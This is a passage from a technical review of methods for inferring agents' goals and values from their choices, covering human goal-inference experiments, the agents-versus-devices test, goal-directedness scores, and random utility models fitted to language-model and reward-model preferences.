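|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | It may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | It may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | Only the latest step matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule H did almost as well as M2 in the first experiment, because the two agree whenever an alien takes the shortest path to one goal. They disagree about some of the animations with a gap in the wall, where the alien went round the wall and then moved in a direction that suited A and B equally. H gives the two goals about equal ratings, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. This mismatch between H and people's ratings is stronger evidence that people consider the whole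 path than the difference of 0.01 between the correlations.

The best-fitting value of β depends on the rest of the model. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for M1 and 2 for M2, although both models were fitted to the same ratings. M1 cannot represent a change of goal, so it has to treat every detour as noise.

M3 has the opposite difficulty, because it could explain any path by adding a stop at every bend. It therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. In the third experiment, both M3 and the participants inferred a stop when the alien made large detours through the same place from different starting points. M1 always predicted the direct route, and M2 treated the detours as changes of mind that could happen anywhere.

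No model matched participants' judgments best in all three experiments, so people may use different ideas of a goal in different situations. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants picked the idea that best explained the paths they were seeing. In each experiment, the model that matched participants best also made the displayed paths most probable, but three experiments are at most weak evidence for this suggestion.

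These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people's judgements, not whether either is right about the agent's goal. The aliens had no goals of their own, because the experimenters designed their paths. Testing accuracy would require agents whose goals are known independently, for example because the experimenter assigned them. The correlations also use averages across participants, which can hide disagreement between people just as pooled choices can.

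### Inferring β along with the goal

An observer watching an unfamiliar agent has to work out how erratic it is as well as what it wants. The observer can infer both at once using Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent in the corridor is equally likely to want A or B, and its β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2.

| Steps observed | Odds for A | Probability that β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
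| 3 towards A | 5.0 to 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 towards A, 1 towards B | 1.7 to 1 | 0.44 |

Three steps toward A suggest that the agent wants A and that it is fairly consistent. A step away from A weakens both conclusions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this idea to their simulated agents, using five possible values of β from 0.2 to 0.8. In open space, a step directly away from the goal costs 2 more than a step towards it, because the agent has to undo it. An agent with β = 0.8 is therefore about 5 times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it, and an agent with β = 0.2 about 1.5 times. The model carries over its estimates of an agent's β and preferences from one trial to the next.

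The model was tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tasks based on what infants expect of other agents. Each episode has eight trials that show how an agent behaves, followed by a test trial with either a plausible or an implausible ending. The model rates an ending as less plausible if it requires a large change in beliefs about the agent's goal or β, or if the actions are improbable under every combination of goal and β. It scores a point when it rates the plausible ending higher, so guessing would give 50%.

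| Task: the observer should expect an agent to | Bayesian model | Best of three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Move efficiently, unless it has done otherwise | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| Seek the object it sought before | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| Have its own preferences, separate from another agent's | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| Seek an object within reach over one out of reach | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| Remove an obstacle when it needs to | 98.5% | 79.9% |

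On the part of the efficiency task that involves irrational agents, where inferring β should help most, the model scored 96.6% and the best network 73.8%. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested a version without β, so we do not know how much of the advantage comes from β. The benchmark also scores only plausibility, so a high score does not show that the estimates of β were accurate.

The model had other advantages. Its designers gave it the rules of the grid and the positions of the objects, and they tuned its plausibility ratings on 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test. Some of these episodes ended implausibly, and the benchmark's training data have no such examples.

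An observer can use the same approach to infer other limitations, such as how quickly an agent forgets. Zhu and colleagues did this for agents whose goal was known. If the goal were also unknown, the observer might struggle to tell an agent that had forgotten where A was from one that had stopped wanting it.

### Agents and devices

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent has a goal. Fitting a goal to behaviour cannot confirm this, because even random behaviour has a best-fitting goal.

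One remedy is to compare the result with what random behaviour would give. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) did this in *States as goal-directed concepts*, using rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. They described each rat's goal by its weights on larger rewards, sooner rewards and choosing the right-hand side. Real rats had higher weights on larger and sooner rewards than simulated rats that chose at random, but not on side. The method picks the weights that give the recorded behaviour the highest score. With the overall size of the weights fixed, this amounts to rescaling the average differences in what the rats did and received. The weights therefore summarise what the behaviour achieved, which may differ from what the rats were trying to achieve.

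Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goal pursuit with a more demanding alternative than random behaviour. They ask whether a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons is an agent or a device. A device has no goal, and its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons, and its mistakes follow the constant-error rule rather than a softmax.

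The observer starts with equal odds on the two hypotheses and does not know the device's rules, the agent's goal or its error rate, so it uses Bayes' rule to average over all the possibilities. A second version of the agent can also change goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Here Orseau and colleagues average over 50 error rates between 0 and 1. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of a path under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation.

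| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can change |

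For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The roundabout path also counts as an agent's, even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary, because a device would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

In the last row, the triangle that switches goals looks much more like a device if the observer assumes its goal is fixed, but overwhelmingly like an agent if the observer allows its goal to change.

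The result also depends on which goals are included. One might say that the triangle in the fourth row wants to avoid walls, but the comparison leaves this out because the only goals are balloons. Enlarging the set of devices can instead favour the device hypothesis. If every computer program counted as a possible device, some devices would plan routes to balloons, and the observer could then prefer the agent hypothesis only for being simpler. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions and call the resulting probability subjective. The experimenters also chose the paths as illustrations, so the paths do not show how often the method would be right about real systems.

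### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores behaviour by how much a goal helps to predict it. For a given goal, the method finds the β whose softmax best predicts the agent's actions. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this softmax gives to the action taken, minus the same figure for a random guess. If there are several decisions, their scores are added together.

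Suppose a mouse can go left or right, cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best-fitting β is log 2. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

For a single choice that a softmax fits exactly, this score is the KL divergence of the agent's choices from a uniform distribution. For the three-goal agent with β = 1, it is 0.266, the same as that agent's information cost. Rescaling the values leaves the score unchanged because the best β adjusts to the unit of value, so the score does not measure how much the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same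 as one that chooses it 80% of the time.

When the goal is unknown, the observer searches a set of possible goals and keeps the highest score, so adding goals to the set can never lower that score. For example, a mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is zero. If the observer adds the goal of being on the left, the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that acts deterministically gets the maximum score if the possible goals include performing its own actions. An observer who leaves out the true goal may get a misleadingly low score.

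One test of the measure used a simulated agent that had to cross a small windy grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell as the agent acted more randomly. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four made the task easier. This lowered the best strategy's score for reaching the target, because many strategies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But the score stayed high when the goal was allowed to vary. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

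A high score rules out random behaviour, but a device can also score highly. A machine that turned automatically towards the smell of cheese would get the maximum score, although Orseau and colleagues might classify it as a device. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare because the maximum rises with the number of decisions and options.

### Disputes over objectivity

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their disagreement with other work is smaller than it seems, because Orseau and colleagues already treat their answer as relative to an observer, and MacDermott and colleagues describe theirs as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Observers who agree on the possible goals and on how the environment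 works will calculate the same score. The dispute is over whether there is a right choice of goals and model.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's weaker examples is a maze with no cheese, where nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any. Every behaviour then scores zero, which they point out is also the highest possible score. But a score of zero only means that the behaviour provides no evidence, which seems right for a maze without cheese.

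Inferring a mouse's goal is harder when a second mouse competes for the cheese, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or might have a poor sense of smell. To calculate the probability of a mouse's action given its goal, the observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the known methods for this soon become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

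Their most general objection is that any goal has more specific versions. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or any food, and all three goals predict the same steps. They argue that looking inside a system does not avoid the problem. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activity, but such a classifier would still have to distinguish a goal from a slightly narrower one.

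Observing behaviour in new situations can settle some of these questions. If an experimenter replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse still comes, it was not after cheese alone. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but many of them will not affect the predictions an observer needs.

It is also hard to tell a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through the cheese, its score for cheese is at least as high as its score for relieving hunger, even if it wants the cheese only because it is hungry. Feeding the mouse beforehand would help separate the two goals, since a mouse that only wanted to relieve its hunger should then lose interest in the cheese.

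## Fitting latent values to the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations without remembering its earlier answers, so researchers can measure its choice frequencies far more easily than a person's or a mouse's. Several groups have fitted random utility models to the results. The fitted values depend partly on how researchers ask the questions and sample the answers.

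### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, usually asking ten times per order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on outcomes that looked close in value and that they had compared least often.

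They then fitted Thurstone's model with normal noise, giving each outcome x its own mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The mean plays the part of the goal value, and its unit is as arbitrary as in the softmax.

Larger language models chose more decisively. Their choices also formed fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The fitted values predicted choices that were not used to fit them, and did so more accurately for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

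This is good evidence that the larger models rank these outcomes fairly consistently. It is weaker evidence about the noise or the size of the gaps between values, because the accuracy test counts only whether the fit picks the more frequent answer, so a fit could score perfectly with every probability wrong. The low rate of cycles is also partly due to the list of outcomes, since almost any agent would choose a kayak over an asteroid strike, and such easy comparisons rarely produce cycles.

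Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates between goods by fitting a curve, a ln N + b, to the value of N units of each good. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The unit of value cancels from such a ratio, as it did when people traded pay for free time. But if two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a ratio of ten, so a small bias in the fitted values can cause a large bias in the exchange rate.

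### Sampling temperature and fitted temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software divides the logits by a sampling temperature T, which the user can set, converts the results into probabilities with a softmax, and draws a token from them. If the answers A and B have logits z(A) and z(B), the log-odds of A over B are (z(A) − z(B))/T.

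The fitted β, by contrast, describes how strongly the choices vary with the values a researcher has inferred.

| Sampling temperature T | Probability of A | Gap in value, if the researcher sets β = 1 | β, if the researcher sets the gap to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network is identical in all three rows. At T = 0 the software always outputs the highest-scoring token, so the fitted gap would be infinite.

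Mazeika and colleagues varied T for two language models and found correlations above 0.99 between the fitted means. This shows that the ranking and relative spacing of the outcomes were stable. But a correlation stays at 1 even if every gap between the means doubles, so it can't be used to detect the effect in the table.

Reading the output probabilities directly removes the effect of sampling temperature. In the example, log p(A) − log p(B) calculated from the undivided scores is 2 at any sampling temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to get the probabilities of all permitted answers from a single query. Providers often report log probabilities instead of scores, but the two differ only by a constant, which cancels in the subtraction.

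Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that sampling from a language model is exactly a random utility model, with the scores as values and Gumbel noise of scale T. They assume that each score is κ times the underlying value, plus a constant for the prompt, so sampled choices depend on κ/T. Reading the scores eliminates T but leaves κ, so large score gaps could reflect either strong preferences or a large κ. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets the unit by fixing σ at 1 for every outcome, and rates decisiveness from 0 for an indifferent model to 1 for a perfectly consistent one. Training that doubled every score gap would raise this rating without changing the ranking of outcomes, so the finding that larger models are more decisive does not by itself show that they have stronger preferences.

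Language models use a softmax in their output step, but this does not show that the softmax rule describes their preferences. Adding an option, reordering the options or rewording the question changes the prompt, so the rule makes testable predictions only if an outcome keeps its value when the prompt changes.

Changing T may affect fitted values less than the formula suggests. Helzner varied T for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each on insurance claims and on gambles with urns, and fitted the models' sensitivity to expected utility. T had a detectable structured effect in only two of the four combinations. Large score gaps may be one reason. With a gap of 12, doubling T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the top answer only from above 0.9999 to 0.998. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, T also affects every token of the reasoning, so the simple division no longer describes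 the result.

### The order of the options

Even large language models sometimes answer A whichever outcome is labelled A. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant answer of A as expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which greatly improved the accuracy of the fits.

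A bias towards one position would produce the same pattern. Suppose outcome x is worth 1 more than y, and appearing first adds 3 to an outcome's log-odds. At T = 1, the language model picks x with probability 0.982 when x is first and 0.119 when it is second. These probabilities average 0.551, which implies a log-odds gap of only 0.20. Averaging the log-odds instead, which are 4 and −2, gives the correct gap of 1. Lowering T to 0.5 should double the log-odds gap, but averaging the probabilities shrinks it to 0.04, because one probability moves closer to 1 and the other closer to 0, which brings their average closer to 0.5.

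Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large position biases in several of the 20 language models they tested, and fitted a separate term for position. If such a term captures the bias, order effects distort the measurement without making the underlying values unstable.

Buchanan and Foster's results count more directly against the softmax form. They asked twelve language models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected ones that were clearly worse. But adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two, which violates independence from irrelevant alternatives. Moving an option within the list could also change its apparent value. The ranking stayed fairly stable, so these changes affected choices mainly when two options were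 nearly equal.

Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the targets. This resembles a parameter-recovery test on a real network, although the test is easier because the network was trained to follow the assumed utility function.

### Wording and the chance to decline

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with questions that they had translated into six other languages, rephrased, given typing errors or relabelled options, or placed after long extracts of computer code. The fitted values remained highly correlated across these changes. By contrast, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that scores for how well a language model matches a culture's values vary greatly with format and phrasing. That undermines those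 scores as measurements, but it is compatible with the stability of Mazeika and colleagues' rankings. A change of wording could alter many choices between options with similar values and still leave options with very different values, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, in the same order.

Forced choices also hide whether a language model has a preference at all. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 language models ranked 16 values when choosing between them in the abstract and when choosing actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Their remaining answers matched their forced choices in the dilemmas better than their answers had when every abstract choice was forced. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from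 about 0.2 to 0.7.

Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas brought the correlation close to zero or below it for many models. Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before ranking the values, which often left them with little data, so the drop in correlation is mainly a measurement problem. But the many neutral answers suggest that some models lack a complete ranking of values in these situations, and a softmax fitted to forced choices would hide this.

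### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for inconsistencies that no single set of values could explain. Seven open language models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a road accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items per task. The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those frequencies. Any fixed values with independent, identically distributed noise satisfy this condition. All seven models violated it in all four tasks, even when the researchers held the wording and order constant.

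Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model can accommodate some of these violations because it allows the variance to differ between outcomes. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, A beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 74% of the time. Genuine cycles are harder to accommodate, since in that model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

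Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several consistent orderings. If a model used the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, which forms a cycle. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each a two-option softmax with its own values and a chance of answering at random. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single set of values did. This kind of mixture is a random utility model with correlated noise, so the result is evidence against a single set of values with independent noise, but not against random utility models in general.

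Different orderings can reflect different guesses about facts as well as different values. Chawla and colleagues measure the effective number of orderings by the exponential of the entropy of their weights, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight. For OLMo 3 7B, this number was 2.4 on the accident dilemmas and 4.9 on city populations, where the orderings can differ only in their guesses about the facts. For Gemma 4 31B, it was 1.0 on the dilemmas, but that model's choices had also failed the transitivity test, so a mixture of orderings cannot fully explain such failures.

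### Stated choices and later actions

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that language models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those choices were still hypothetical. In their experiments, models chose between two tasks and then had to perform the one they picked. All 20 models had similar preferences. For example, nearly all most preferred questions that prompted the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. These results are evidence of stable dispositions to choose, though preference strength still combines value with β.

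Values fitted to a language model's choices may not motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted values for seven language models that predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked each model to write an essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know the promised outcome chose the entry written for a highly valued outcome over one written for a low-valued outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models to make a strong effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

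This undermines the inference from fitted values to goals, but not the fit to the choices themselves. A conscientious employee might also write equally well for either sponsor while caring which one paid. In some cases, consequences did matter. Entries were worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, and *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that language models' persistence in a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences predicted refusals to help and advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

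### Reward models and pooled preferences

Developers use a similar fit when they train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that reproduce their choices under the Bradley–Terry rule. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The scores reflect the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, not those of the language model.

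Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the scores mean when those people disagree. They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. The main idea takes three steps:

1. At the best fit, a small change in any response's score cannot improve the predictions. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this means that each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones.
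2. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total against the whole set.
3. It therefore has a higher actual total too, so the scores and the Borda counts give the same ranking.

Their proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists and doesn't affect this conclusion.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. Without the penalty, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. If C were missing from the data, A would score 0.41 more than B.

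The fitted values can also fail to reflect how strongly people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an advice service asks students whether they want information about a grant for low-income families. Suppose reading it loses 1 unit of value for each of the 80% who don't need it and gains 10 for each of the rest. Students gain 1.2 on average, but the fitted score is higher for leaving the information out than for including it, by log 4, or about 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if disagreement acts like independent, identically distributed noise with a reasonably ordinary distribution. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone.

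They address this by estimating a distribution of values for each response. One version gives each distribution a mean and a variance, using the same formula as Mazeika and colleagues. They tested it on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the estimated variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels. But it treats the values of two responses as independent draws, so it cannot represent a group of people who like one response and dislike the other.

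Later work models such groups more directly. Chawla and colleagues list methods that use hidden annotator types, variables for individual users and mixtures of preferences. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a population as a mixture of types, each with its own values and either Gumbel or normal noise. Researchers generally need to know which comparisons came from the same person to learn the types, as with the earlier populations that ranked four goals differently.
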